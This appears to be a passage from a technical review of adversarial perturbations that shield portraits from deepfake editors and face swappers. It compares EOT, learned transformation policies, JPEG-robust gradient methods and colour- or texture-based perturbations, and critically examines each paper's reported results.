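Box blur was among the best single choices. Perturbations computed with it kept similarity between 0.24 and 0.38 against blur, noise and changes of colour space. Motion blur and Gaussian blur also transferred well, but median blur did not. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, so the gradient for each output pixel reaches only one input pixel. Median blur may transfer less well because it lacks the smoothing that makes other blurs useful during the calculation.

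The result for colour changes differs from what Arnab and colleagues found, which was that perturbations trained on blur transferred poorly to colour changes. Arnab and colleagues worked with segmentation networks and changed each pixel's colour separately, whereas Yao and colleagues used a face swapper. Transformations that work well for training on one kind of network may therefore need checking on another.

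Perturbations computed with hue changes averaged 0.47 over all tests, which is close to no protection. Plain PGD, which includes no transformations in the calculation, did better, averaging 0.36 in the same paper's later comparison, so including a badly chosen transformation can be worse than including none. Solarising, sharpening, swirling and both flips also produced perturbations that mostly failed on other transformations.

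Blur and geometric changes were the hardest for perturbations to withstand, unless the perturbations had been computed with similar transformations. JPEG compression was also difficult, and most perturbations computed without it left similarity above 0.5. Reduced precision and the removal of Fourier frequencies were easier to withstand.

A low similarity score does not always mean that the perturbation worked. The score was about 0.07 under a vertical flip because SimSwap cannot extract the identity from an upside-down face. This lowers the average score for geometric changes even on unprotected photos.

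### Learning which transformations to use

Yao and colleagues concluded that the distribution of transformations should be learned. In their method, expectation over learned distribution of transformation (EOLT), a small neural network called the policy network takes the photo as input and assigns a probability to each of 270 combinations of transformation and strength (30 transformations at nine strengths). PGD then samples transformations according to these probabilities.

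Training the policy network is awkward, because a random draw between "box blur" and "hue" has no gradient. Yao and colleagues use REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning that needs only a score for each result:

1. For one photo, draw ten sequences of six transformations from the current probabilities.
2. Use each sequence to compute a perturbation with a single PGD step.
3. Apply all validation transformations to each perturbed photo, run the face swapper and record the average damage r.
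4. Subtract the mean damage of the ten sequences from each r.
5. Make the sequences with above-average damage more probable and the others less probable.

The last step lowers the following loss, where m is the number of sequences, r̄ is their mean damage and pⱼ is the probability of drawing sequence j:

loss = −(1/m) · Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄) · log pⱼ

Suppose there were only two sequences, one mostly blurs with a damage of 0.3 and the other mostly hue changes with a damage of 0.1. The mean damage is 0.2, so the blur sequence gets a weight of +0.1 and the hue sequence gets −0.1. The network then becomes more likely to choose blur for similar photos. Without subtracting the mean, both weights would be positive, and the update would push up the probability of any sequence the network drew.

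A cap keeps the probability of any single combination at or below one sixth. Otherwise the network could assign nearly all the probability to a few transformations. Training takes a lot of compute because scoring one photo with 30 validation transformations requires 300 runs of the face swapper, and training goes through 1,000 photos five times. Afterwards, the owner can use the same policy network for new portraits.

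In a version with nine training transformations, the policy network assigned high probabilities to Gaussian blur and uniform noise and near-zero probabilities to solarising and hue changes. These probabilities agree with the tests of single transformations, although the network never received their results.

### Results with known transformations

The table gives identity similarity for 1,000 pairs of portraits not used to train the policy network. Lower values mean better protection. All methods ran 150 steps with a budget of 0.05, and EOT drew from the 30 transformations with equal probability.

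| Processing of the photo | Unprotected | PGD | EOT | EOLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 0.192 | 0.304 | 0.181 |
| Noise | 0.495 | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.258 |
| Colour space | 0.494 | 0.310 | 0.342 | 0.239 |
| Blur | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.297 | 0.234 |
| Stylisation | 0.473 | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.212 |
| Compression | 0.498 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.236 |
| Geometry | 0.438 | 0.363 | 0.293 | 0.255 |
| All 30 transformations | 0.482 | 0.360 | 0.322 | 0.238 |

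Plain PGD protects well, but blurring the photo raises similarity from 0.192 to 0.521 and removes almost all the protection. EOT solves this problem but gives weaker protection when the editor doesn't process the photo, with a similarity of 0.304, well above PGD's 0.192. EOT is also slightly worse than PGD against noise, colour changes and stylisation. Its overall average is still better than PGD's because it does better against blur, compression and geometric changes. DF-RAP, a method designed for compression by social networks, averaged 0.375 and also did worse than EOT.

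EOLT has the lowest similarity in every row and is 26% below EOT overall. The worst category also matters, because an editor whose first attempt is disrupted can try several kinds of processing and keep the best result. That category is blur for PGD (0.521) and noise for both EOT (0.359) and EOLT (0.258).

EOLT beats EOT by a surprisingly large margin when the editor uses the same 30 transformations. EOT with equal probabilities aims to maximise the average damage over this list, which is also what the policy network is rewarded for. If PGD found the best possible perturbation, changing the probabilities could not improve that average. EOLT's advantage therefore suggests that ordinary EOT gets stuck, perhaps because hue and similar transformations keep pushing pixel values in unhelpful directions.

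The table measures identity, but PGD maximises the distance between pictures. Yao and colleagues also recorded that distance during training, and it too was higher with EOLT. Running EOT for longer would probably not close the gap, since its results stopped improving after about 50 steps. Drawing many more transformations at each step might close it, but they did not report that experiment.

EOLT does slightly better than PGD even on unprocessed photos, the only case PGD optimises for. Including useful transformations may help the search escape poor solutions. In segmentation tests by Arnab and colleagues, most perturbations computed with transformations likewise did more damage on unprocessed pictures than ordinary perturbations did.

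### Transformations the owner did not foresee

Yao and colleagues also tested perturbations on transformations left out of both the calculation and the validation. In one test, the calculation covered every category of transformation, but the editor used different transformations from those categories. The owner might prepare for box blur and motion blur, for example, and the editor might use Gaussian blur. In the other test, the owner prepared only with blur and stylisation, the policy network's validation used noise and geometry, and the editor used colour changes and compression. The table shows the similarity for the editor's transformations.

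| Method | New transformations from known categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.518 | 0.507 |
| PGD | 0.393 | 0.335 |
| EOT | 0.380 | 0.364 |
| EOLT | 0.281 | 0.280 |

EOT can protect an image less well than plain PGD, which ignores transformations, if it prepares for the wrong ones. This happened in the test with new categories of transformation. Five of the eight transformations in that test change the colour space, which does relatively little harm to ordinary perturbations, so preparing for blur had little benefit to offset its drawbacks.

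EOLT kept most of its advantage in both tests. However, the new categories were somewhat related to the old ones. Blur and JPEG both remove fine patterns, so a perturbation prepared for blur is already partly prepared for JPEG. Both tests also used the portraits on which the policy network had trained, but this probably matters little, because in the main comparison EOLT scored 0.242 on training portraits and 0.238 on new ones.

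Preparing for the wrong categories also weakened EOLT. On unprocessed photos, preparing only with blur and stylisation raised its similarity to 0.226, compared with 0.191 for plain PGD on the same portraits.

### The conditions of these tests

All the reported EOLT results assume white-box access to the generator. Yao and colleagues mention ReFace, a diffusion-based face swapper, as a second system for evaluation but report no results for it, so the published figures do not show that a distribution learned on SimSwap helps against another program. EOLT's developers also ran the comparison themselves, tuning the policy network's settings for this task but taking the PGD settings from earlier work.

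Every method had the same budget, but the perturbations may not have been equally visible. The paper does not report how closely the protected portraits match the originals, so some of EOLT's advantage could come from coarser, more conspicuous changes.

The editor's processing was also simpler than what most photos go through online. All portraits were 256 by 256 pixels from the start, as in the tests of Baek and colleagues, and the list of 30 transformations has no separate entry for shrinking a large photo. In the examples Yao and colleagues show, each portrait goes through a single transformation before the swap, whereas a photo online may be cropped, shrunk and JPEG-compressed in succession. EOT can handle such a chain by treating the whole sequence as one transformation t, but protection against each operation separately does not guarantee protection against the sequence.

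## Surviving JPEG and social-media processing

A photo owner who expects the image to be blurred can apply the blur before the generator and run PGD through both. The same approach fails for JPEG because its rounding step gives PGD no useful gradient. Let z be a DCT coefficient divided by its quantisation step, and [z] the nearest whole number. A small change in z, such as from 1.27 to 1.28, usually leaves [z] unchanged, so the derivative of [z] is zero everywhere except halfway between two whole numbers, where [z] jumps and has no derivative. *FaceGuard* (2021), a method that marks photographs so that software can detect later manipulation, had to work around the same problem.

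Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so if one derivative is zero, the whole gradient is zero. Fardin and colleagues backpropagated through ordinary JPEG to the photo at three quality settings and found that the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel. With that gradient, PGD would return its random starting point.

JPEG's DCT and colour conversion are matrix multiplications with well-defined derivatives, as *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) explains, so they don't cause the problem that the rounding does. The owner can replace the rounding with a smooth function, keep it and replace only its derivative, or train a neural network to imitate the whole compression.

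### A smooth function instead of rounding

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, placed an approximation of JPEG inside the image classifier they were attacking. They replaced rounding with a third-order polynomial, according to *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024):

r(z) = [z] + (z − [z])³

The derivative of the rounding approximation is 3(z − [z])², which is zero only at whole numbers. The approximation never differs from true rounding by more than 0.5³, or 0.125.

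Shin and Song combined several copies of the classifier, each with a different compression level. Their images fooled a classifier that used JPEG as a defence up to 691 times as often as images from the baseline method. In that case the baseline can have succeeded on at most 0.14% of images, so we can infer little from the ratio about how often the new images worked.

*Content Authentication for Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2018), which deals with tracing the origin of photographs, uses a sine curve instead:

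r(z) = z − sin(2πz)/(2π)

The sine curve's derivative is 1 − cos(2πz). The polynomial still jumps halfway between whole numbers, from 0.125 above the lower number to 0.125 below the higher one. The sine curve is continuous but less accurate, because near the halfway point it lies almost half a step from the rounded value.

### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator, which *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* traces to 2013 work by Bengio and colleagues, computes the rounded value [z] in the forward pass exactly as a real encoder would. In the backward pass, it uses a derivative of 1, as if rounding had left z unchanged.

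At quality 50, the slowest horizontal brightness pattern has a step of 11. If its coefficient in the protected photo is currently 14, then z = 14/11 ≈ 1.27.

| Method | r(z) | Restored coefficient | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real JPEG | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 1.02 | 11.2 | 0.22 |
| Sine curve | 1.12 | 12.3 | 1.14 |
| Straight-through estimator | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Suppose also that the damage to the edit grows by 0.5 for each unit added to the restored coefficient. The gradient is then 0 through real JPEG, 0.11 through the polynomial, 0.57 through the sine curve and 0.5 through the straight-through estimator. With any of the three replacements, the positive gradient leads PGD to raise the coefficient. Once it passes 16.5, a real encoder rounds up to 2 and the decoder restores 22. Raising the original coefficient by 2.5 changes the pixels by only about a third of a grey level, but it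 raises the restored coefficient by 11.

The methods differ more on patterns that JPEG deletes. The finest brightness pattern has a quantization step of 99. If its coefficient is 5, as it might be on smooth skin, a budget of 6.4 grey levels cannot raise it far enough to survive. The derivative is 0.008 for the polynomial and 0.05 for the sine curve, so the pattern has little effect on PGD's updates. The straight-through estimator still gives a derivative of 1, so PGD may use the budget on a change that JPEG will remove.

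This is a general weakness of the straight-through estimator. The estimator treats rounding as having a derivative of 1, so the encoder's other steps and the decoder's inverse steps cancel in the backward pass, except for chroma subsampling. The result is the generator's ordinary gradient, computed at the compressed photo. It shows which changes to the compressed photo would damage the edit, but not which changes will survive JPEG compression.

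Smooth functions have the opposite problem of letting through changes that real JPEG removes. If a perturbation raises the slow pattern's coefficient from 0 to 4, a real encoder rounds it back to 0, but the polynomial leaves it at 0.5 and the sine curve at 2.7. PGD could combine many such changes into a perturbation that appears to work during optimization but disappears from the real JPEG file.

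*Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) avoids a similar problem in image-compression networks, which might learn to undo a smooth approximation of rounding. It uses real rounding in the forward pass and the derivative of a smooth function in the backward pass. A photo owner who does the same would get an accurate version of the compressed photo and a gradient pointing towards patterns that are likely to survive.

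### TAFIM's results at different qualities

TAFIM, the trained network that makes edits come out as a plain colour, uses the sine curve. At each training step, Aneja and colleagues compressed the protected photo at a random quality from 1 to 99 before passing it to the generator. This is EOT with JPEG as the transformation. They tested the finished network with real JPEG, so changes that survive only the sine-curve version could not improve the results.

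The results are graphs and example pictures for a generator that reconstructs faces, whose output the perturbations are meant to turn white. At JPEG quality 80, a perturbation network trained without compression still disrupted the output, but training with random qualities brought it much closer to white. A network trained only at quality 80 was robust at that setting but failed at quality 30, where the network trained with random qualities did best.

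The step sizes help explain this failure. In common JPEG software, the step for the slow pattern is 4 at quality 80 and 18 at quality 30. A change of 5 to a zero coefficient survives at quality 80, but quality 30 rounds any change smaller than 9 back to zero. Training a network only at quality 80 doesn't push it to make larger changes.

Drawing qualities evenly from 1 to 99 may also weaken protection at more common settings, because about half of the training photos are compressed at quality 50 or below, where the damage to the picture is often visible. Aneja and colleagues did not compare narrower ranges.

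They also compressed photos twice, at quality 30 and then at quality 80, and the protection held. This is an easy case of repeated compression because, after the first pass, every coefficient of the slow pattern is a multiple of 18, and rounding it to a multiple of 4 moves it by at most 2. The second pass would do more harm if someone cropped or resized the photo in between, because the new 8 by 8 blocks would no longer line up with the old ones.

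In a separate comparison of rounding methods, the sine curve worked best. Using true rounding in the forward pass and the sine curve's derivative in the backward pass gave comparable results. Both did better than the polynomial, even though the polynomial is closer to true rounding than the sine curve. This may be because the polynomial's derivative averages 0.25, compared with 1 for the sine curve, so less of the gradient reaches the network that produces the perturbation. Aneja and colleagues also tried leaving out the rounding, but they did not test the straight-through estimator.

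### MetaCloak-JPEG

Fardin and colleagues published a recent version of the straight-through approach, MetaCloak-JPEG, in April 2026. It is meant to stop DreamBooth rather than GANs. DreamBooth trains a diffusion model further on four to eight photos of a person so that it can generate new pictures of them. Because DreamBooth would train on the protected photos, MetaCloak-JPEG alternates between training a substitute diffusion model on them and updating the perturbation with PGD.

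At each of 200 steps, the method draws four random transformations. The paper states that about 70% of them include JPEG, but the probabilities in its table add up to 85%: 40% for JPEG alone, 30% for JPEG followed by blurring, flipping or cropping, and 15% for the reverse order.

Compression starts light, at quality 95, and the minimum quality falls steadily to 50 during the first 100 steps of the calculation. After that, the method draws the quality from the full range of 50 to 95. Fardin and colleagues chose this schedule because heavy compression at the start makes the gradients noisy, before the perturbation has any useful structure.

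The evidence that it works is very limited. Fardin and colleagues tested four portraits with a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels. They measured the diffusion model's denoising loss, which is higher when the model reconstructs a photo badly, but did not generate any DreamBooth pictures from the portraits. They compared their method with PhotoGuard, an earlier method for disrupting diffusion models that does not take JPEG into account.

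| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 |
| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 |

MetaCloak-JPEG has the highest loss at all nine JPEG qualities tested, but the standard deviations range from about 0.05 to 0.18, as large as many of the differences between methods. At five of the qualities, photos protected with PhotoGuard have a lower loss than unprotected photos. The measurements are probably too noisy to rank the methods reliably at any single quality. The results table still contains a note to fill in the exact numbers, so the figures may not be final.

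The reported "JPEG survival rate" of 91.3% does not mean that 91.3% of photos stayed protected. It compares the perturbation before and after compression:

survival = √(cosine similarity × size ratio)

The size ratio is at most 1. Without the square root, the score would be 0.83, and the starting point of the calculation, which Fardin and colleagues put at about 35%, would be 0.12. This is a considerable improvement, but it concerns the perturbation rather than its effect on DreamBooth.

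Fardin and colleagues credit the straight-through estimator with moving the perturbation into the lower frequencies that JPEG preserves. Their evidence is that it produces a gradient at every pixel, while ordinary JPEG produces none. A gradient lets PGD change the photo, but the estimator's derivative is the same for every frequency, so something else may have caused the shift. One possible cause is blur, which is among the sampled transformations and would favour low frequencies by itself. The researchers list a comparison with and without the estimator as future work.

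The MetaCloak-JPEG paper describes its method as the first to make perturbations robust by passing gradients through JPEG, but Shin and Song had already done this for classifiers in 2017, and TAFIM did it for face editing in 2021.

### Training a network to imitate a platform

*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) cites earlier findings that social networks apply many unknown lossy operations to photos in addition to JPEG compression. A photo's owner cannot express these operations as formulas, but can observe their results by uploading pictures and downloading them again.

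*Three-in-One* (2024), a method for preventing face search engines from finding a person's pictures, describes this as the most direct way to make perturbations robust. However, PGD would need new uploads at every step, and the platform would return pictures without gradients. The usual solution is to train a neural network S on pairs of pictures, where uᵢ is the uploaded file and dᵢ the downloaded one:

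minimise Σᵢ ‖S(uᵢ) − dᵢ‖²

Once trained, S replaces the platform in the calculation. All its operations have usable derivatives, so PGD can compute gradients through S and the generator together.

The 2023 paper builds S from two parts. A differentiable JPEG layer simulates the compression that nearly all platforms use, and a U-Net, a network that outputs an image, imitates the platforms' other processing. The paper reports that this combination imitates platforms much better than a simple network that learns JPEG from examples. *Three-in-One* also combines a learned network with differentiable JPEG. It divides the picture into a grid and processes each square separately, then joins the squares and processes the whole picture again.

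The perturbation in the 2023 paper has to mislead the target both with and without S. Applied to photo editing, this would mean maximising

‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖² + λ · ‖G(S(x + δ)) − G(S(x))‖²

where λ sets the importance of the processed photo. The first term maintains protection for photos that reach the editor unprocessed.

*Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* reports that, in tests on Facebook, WeChat and QQ, the improvement in success rate over earlier methods could exceed 60%. The gains were largest with small perturbations. This is useful evidence that imitating a platform's processing can prepare a perturbation for real platforms, but the targets were not GANs that edit photographs.

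*DF-RAP* (Qu, Xi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to deepfakes. It uses ComGAN, a GAN trained beforehand to imitate the compression of social networks. While the perturbation is being computed, the protected photo passes through ComGAN before reaching the face generator, so PGD optimizes for changes that still disrupt the generator after compression.

A perturbation designed to survive compression may not survive other processing. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested DF-RAP on StarGAN and found that mild Gaussian blur reduced its success rate from 100% to about 3%. They did not test JPEG or social-media uploads, so their result does not contradict the claim that DF-RAP survives social-media processing. Blur removes a perturbation's fine detail, much of which can survive light compression.

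Unlike a JPEG formula, the imitation network S is a neural network like the generator, so small changes to its input might distort its output. PGD could then find a perturbation exploiting a flaw in S that the real platform does not share. Only an actual upload can rule this out, because the calculation would show heavy damage to the edit even though the downloaded photo could be edited normally.

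### Why platforms are hard to predict

Fardin and colleagues assume that every major platform compresses photos as JPEGs at a quality between 50 and 95. Even if this is correct, the image the editor receives depends on more than the quality setting.

Resizing is the most obvious complication. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) models photo-sharing services as halving a photo's width and height, then applying JPEG compression. If the owner adds a horizontal wave 8 pixels long, the halving shortens it to 4 pixels, and its step in the example brightness table rises from 10 to 24. To survive on smooth skin at the same quality setting of 50, the wave's coefficient now has to reach 12 instead of 5. To predict how much the photo will shrink, the owner has to know its original size and the platform's size limit.

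Photos often go through several such steps. For example, a phone saves the picture as a JPEG, a messaging service compresses it again, and the recipient may post a cropped screenshot elsewhere. If the owner adds the perturbation after the first step, the later ones still affect it. TAFIM's test compresses the picture twice without changing its size or position, so it covers only a small part of this process.

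Some services convert pictures to formats other than JPEG, such as WebP, which predicts each block from its surroundings and compresses the difference between the prediction and the actual block. Calculations based on JPEG's tables don't apply to these formats, and a network that imitates compression must be trained on examples of the new format.

Platforms can also change their software without notice. The owner can collect new pairs and retrain the imitation, but this helps only with future uploads. If a platform recompresses its stored pictures, the old perturbation has to survive processing that did not exist when the owner computed it. Copies that other people have already saved remain as they are.

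Yao and colleagues found that a perturbation has to be calculated with the transformations the image will undergo, but an owner who doesn't know how a platform processes images may leave one out. Combining differentiable JPEG with random resizing, cropping and blur covers at least the likely operations, and an imitation of a particular platform's processing can add operations that are harder to describe.

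Researchers do not appear to have published any tests from 2025 or 2026 in which they uploaded protected portraits to current platforms, downloaded them and ran a GAN editor on the results. Claims that a perturbation survives today's social networks therefore rest mainly on simulations and older uploads. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) criticises existing evaluations for often overlooking the gap between ideal settings and actual use.

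## Putting the perturbation in colour and texture

Anti-Forgery, which Wang and colleagues published in 2022, is designed to make a perturbation survive without simulating a particular platform. It changes a photo's colours but not its lightness. Of two methods from 2025, one concentrates the perturbation in hair and other textured areas, and the other avoids the slowly varying patterns that people notice most. All three are meant to make the perturbation hard to see, which can conflict with making it survive.

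### Lab colour and the Anti-Forgery algorithm

Image files usually store red, green and blue values, and the lightness of a pixel depends on all three. The Lab colour space separates lightness from colour. L runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a from −128 (green) to +127 (red), and b from −128 (blue) to +127 (yellow). The scales are meant to make equal numerical differences look about equally large to a person.

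Anti-Forgery adds one perturbation to a and another to b:

```
θa, θb ← starting values
repeat 500 times:
    c ← a different edit instruction
    L, a, b ← photo converted to Lab
    x′ ← (L, a + θa, b + θb) converted back to RGB
    loss ← distance between G(x′, c) and a target image
    change θa and θb slightly so that the loss falls
    clip θa and θb to the range from −ε to ε
return x′
```

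The target can be black, white or random noise. The owner can also reverse the sign of the loss to push the output away from the normal edit. The conversion between Lab and RGB has usable derivatives, so backpropagation can pass through it. Some Lab colours have no RGB equivalent, so an implementation has to clip the converted values, which the printed algorithm leaves out.

Wang and colleagues argue that perturbations computed in RGB are "sparse" and therefore easy to detect and destroy, while Anti-Forgery's are continuous and look natural. "Sparse" is an odd description of PGD, which changes nearly every pixel value. Anti-Forgery's algorithm also doesn't require neighbouring pixels to change by similar amounts, so θa can alternate between +ε and −ε from one pixel to the next.

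They also point out that red, green and blue are strongly correlated in photographs, so a natural change should alter all three at once. This is a better argument for changing lightness than for changing colour, because a colour change can move the channels in different directions. On a medium grey (L = 60), for example, raising *a* by 6.4 units raises red by about 12 grey levels, lowers green by about 4 and hardly affects blue.

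### Results on StarGAN

Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Forgery on CelebA portraits of 256 by 256 pixels with a budget of 0.05. They compared it with PGD, run for ten steps, and Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), run for 500 steps with the standard optimiser Adam. Anti-Forgery also uses 500 steps of Adam, so C&W is the fairer comparison. The table shows the percentage of StarGAN outputs that reached the usual threshold, an L² difference of 0.05.

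| Processing of the photo | PGD | C&W | Anti-Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG | 41.3% | 45.2% | 54.1% |
| JPEG, with a budget of 0.1 | 83.5% | 81.2% | 90.7% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Blur, included in the optimisation | 77.9% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

Anti-Forgery has the highest success rate in every row with processing, but it leads C&W by only 6 to 10 percentage points. Doubling the budget adds 36 to 42 points under JPEG with every method. Including blur in the optimisation, as EOT does, adds about 80 points. An owner who runs ordinary PGD with blur in the optimisation is therefore far better protected against blur than one who runs Anti-Forgery without it.

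Wang and colleagues chose a budget of 0.05 because stronger perturbations made the photos look unnatural. The 90.7% comes from the larger budget, which they reject for normal use.

Colour seems to help most when the perturbation is also optimised to withstand blur. In that setting, the mean L² difference is 0.302 for Anti-Forgery, 0.114 for C&W and 0.096 for PGD, a much wider gap than in the success rates. However, the paper doesn't specify the blurs used in the optimisation or the JPEG quality, so it is hard to tell how demanding these tests were. It also doesn't test resizing.

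### Is the comparison fair?

PGD and C&W were designed to work on unprocessed photos, not to survive JPEG or blur. Anti-Forgery's advantage over them shows that changing colours helps a little when the perturbations aren't optimised to survive processing. It doesn't show that Anti-Forgery beats EOT with well-chosen transformations or the spread-spectrum method of Ruiz and colleagues. The last row of the table is the closest comparison.

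The budgets also limit different quantities. In RGB, a budget of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 allows each value to change by up to 6.4 grey levels. Wang and colleagues don't state the scale for Lab. If they rescaled a and b to run from −1 to 1, the same budget would allow a change of up to 6.4 units in each. Raising both by that amount on a medium grey would raise red by about 16 grey levels, two and a half times the change the baselines are allowed. Anti-Forgery chooses only two numbers per pixel instead of three, but each may have more effect.

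Their measurements of the protected photos suggest that this did not give Anti-Forgery a large advantage. The mean squared change per pixel value was 27.9 for Anti-Forgery and 29.8 for PGD, whose square roots are 5.3 and 5.5 grey levels. Structural similarity to the original was higher for Anti-Forgery, at 0.953 against 0.914. The choice of optimiser may explain why the changes stayed moderate. Adam usually moves a value by no more than about the learning rate at each step, here 0.0001, so 500 steps move it by at most about 0.05. Only values that Adam pushes in the same direction at almost every step can reach the limit, whereas PGD's sign steps drive most values there.

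### Is colour the reason it survives?

JPEG stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so only smooth colour patterns should survive it. Wang and colleagues claim that Anti-Forgery's perturbation is smooth, which would explain its lead under JPEG.

The paper's supplement compares four colour spaces by their mean L² differences on StarGAN. HSV describes a colour by hue, saturation and brightness, and CMYK by amounts of printing ink.

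| Processing of the photo | RGB | Lab | HSV | CMYK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 0.031 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

Lab scores highest in every row, 53% to 71% above RGB. But the RGB figures for JPEG and the strongest blur are identical to PGD's in the main experiment, so the RGB column probably comes from ten steps of PGD and the Lab column from 500 steps of Adam. If so, the table mixes the effects of colour space and optimiser. Under JPEG, Lab scores only 35% higher than C&W, which scored 0.043. HSV comes within 10% of Lab under JPEG, and the paper doesn't say whether the HSV version also changed brightness.

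The blur results count against the claim that the perturbation is smooth. A blur of σ = 1 reduces Anti-Forgery's mean L² difference from 1.302 to 0.049, a loss of 96%. The same blur leaves a wave 8 pixels long with 73% of its amplitude. If the generator were linear, about half of the squared damage from such a wave would survive, and a 96% loss would correspond to waves only about 3.5 pixels long. Much of the damage must therefore come from fine colour patterns.

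A small part of the perturbation may survive JPEG because Lab's L and JPEG's Y measure brightness differently. Raising Lab's a channel by 6.4 on a medium grey leaves L unchanged but raises Y by about 1.3 grey levels. JPEG at quality 50 preserves a change of that size if the pattern varies slowly across the image. Nobody appears to have measured how much this contributes.

Perturbing colour instead of brightness could also make the attack less effective. In *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space*, Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) perturbed 5,000 images for three classifiers and measured the change in brightness (Y) and colour (Cb and Cr). With PGD and a budget of 0.04 on the classifier ResNet50, the distance was 9.1 in Y, 6.0 in Cb and 6.1 in Cr. Y had the largest share in every image. Independent random changes to red, green and blue would spread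 almost evenly over the three channels, so the conversion to YCbCr doesn't by itself explain the larger change in Y. Pestana and colleagues also fooled the classifiers more often, for the same amount of change, when they perturbed only Y, which they attribute to the importance of shape and texture for classifiers.

StarGAN may be different because many of the edits in these tests change hair colour. Without processing, Anti-Forgery's mean damage was only 8% below C&W's, so leaving lightness untouched reduced the damage only slightly on this generator. The ablation that would settle this is missing. It would apply the same optimiser once to L alone and once to a and b alone, with equally visible changes.

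Confining the perturbation to colour also gives the editor an easy countermeasure. Someone who knows about the method can convert the photo to Lab and blur only a and b, leaving L sharp. The photo would lose little visible detail, since people see fine detail mainly through lightness. Ordinary colour adjustment could also interfere with the perturbation, and Yao and colleagues list it with compression and resizing as processing that happens when people share pictures. Wang and colleagues tested neither colour adjustment nor selective blurring. They did test MagDR, and their colour perturbation kept more of its effect against it than PGD's did.

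They mention cropping as a weakness. The perturbation covers the whole picture, so an editor who cuts away the background removes part of it. They propose restricting the perturbation to the inside of the face, but left this for later work.

### Other generators and face swapping

With no processing applied, Anti-Forgery disrupted 85.3% of outputs from AttGAN and 93.1% from Fader Network, two other generators that edit facial attributes, compared with 84.1% and 91.4% for C&W. When Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation on one of the three attribute editors and used it on another, Anti-Forgery's success rate fell to between 7% and 35%, and C&W did slightly better in most cases. So any advantage Anti-Forgery has over PGD in transferring to new generators seems to come from the optimiser, not from the colours.

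Anti-Forgery was much less effective against face swapping. It disrupted 4.2% of the swaps made with the program faceswap, even though the perturbed photos had not been processed further. PGD disrupted 5.4% and C&W 3.9%, so the failure is not specific to colour perturbations.

The threshold may exaggerate this failure. The disrupted swaps had an average PSNR of 17.2 decibels relative to the normal swaps, close to the 16.0 for AttGAN, where most outputs counted as disrupted. But the mean L² difference was 0.029 for the swaps and 0.103 for AttGAN. These figures would be consistent if the face-swapping program's pixel values ran from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, which would make the threshold of 0.05 four times as strict for the swaps. Alternatively, the tables may contain an error, because PSNR and L² are inconsistent elsewhere too, for instance in Anti-Forgery's results under JPEG.

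Li and colleagues later tested Anti-Forgery on SimSwap and found that it prevented only 26% of swaps, with an average identity similarity of 0.472. White-blur, their version of Ruiz and colleagues' method, prevented 90%, with a similarity of 0.263. A 3-by-3-pixel Gaussian blur reduced Anti-Forgery's success rate to 2%. In their StarGAN tests, blur reduced it from 100% to 3.2%. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* re-tested Anti-Forgery and six other methods in 2026.

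### Hiding the perturbation in texture

Zhang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation*, place most of the perturbation in textured areas because people notice it less there than on smooth skin. Their method trains a network to produce the protected photo, in these steps:

1. Convert the photo to grey and smooth it with a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness and so keeps edges sharp.
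2. Extract features from the result and describe their texture with local binary patterns. Each value is compared with its eight neighbours. A neighbour that is at least as high counts as 1 and any other as 0, which gives an eight-digit binary code.
3. Use Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which regions most influence a network's answer, to make a map of the photo with a pretrained classifier (ResNet50).
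4. Combine the texture codes with the map and turn them into a perturbation that is strongest where both indicate important texture.

Training penalises visible changes to the photo and rewards differences between the normal and the disrupted edit. It also rewards the network when the attention of a second classifier, a vision transformer, falls on different regions of the two edits. The method sets no fixed limit on how far a pixel value can change, so only the penalty constrains it.

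On CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution portraits, photos protected by the texture method had a PSNR of 39.9 decibels and a structural similarity of 0.962, compared with 38.1 and 0.953 for Anti-Forgery. The texture method disrupted every output of StarGAN and AGGAN, 93.1% for StarGAN-V2, 64.8% for HiSD and 51.2% for AttGAN, an average of 81.8%. The StarGAN-V2 figure overstates how well the person is protected, because the damage was mainly in the hair and background and the face had no noticeable faults.

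Zhang and colleagues' comparison with Anti-Forgery is doubtful. They report that it had a success rate of 100% on StarGAN but less than 0.1% on AttGAN, AGGAN and HiSD, whereas Li and colleagues disrupted all HiSD outputs with Anti-Forgery on CelebA. Zhang and colleagues give only one PSNR for all the photos protected by Anti-Forgery, so they probably computed its perturbations on StarGAN and reused them for the other generators. That would test transfer, and Anti-Forgery's perturbations were already known to transfer poorly.

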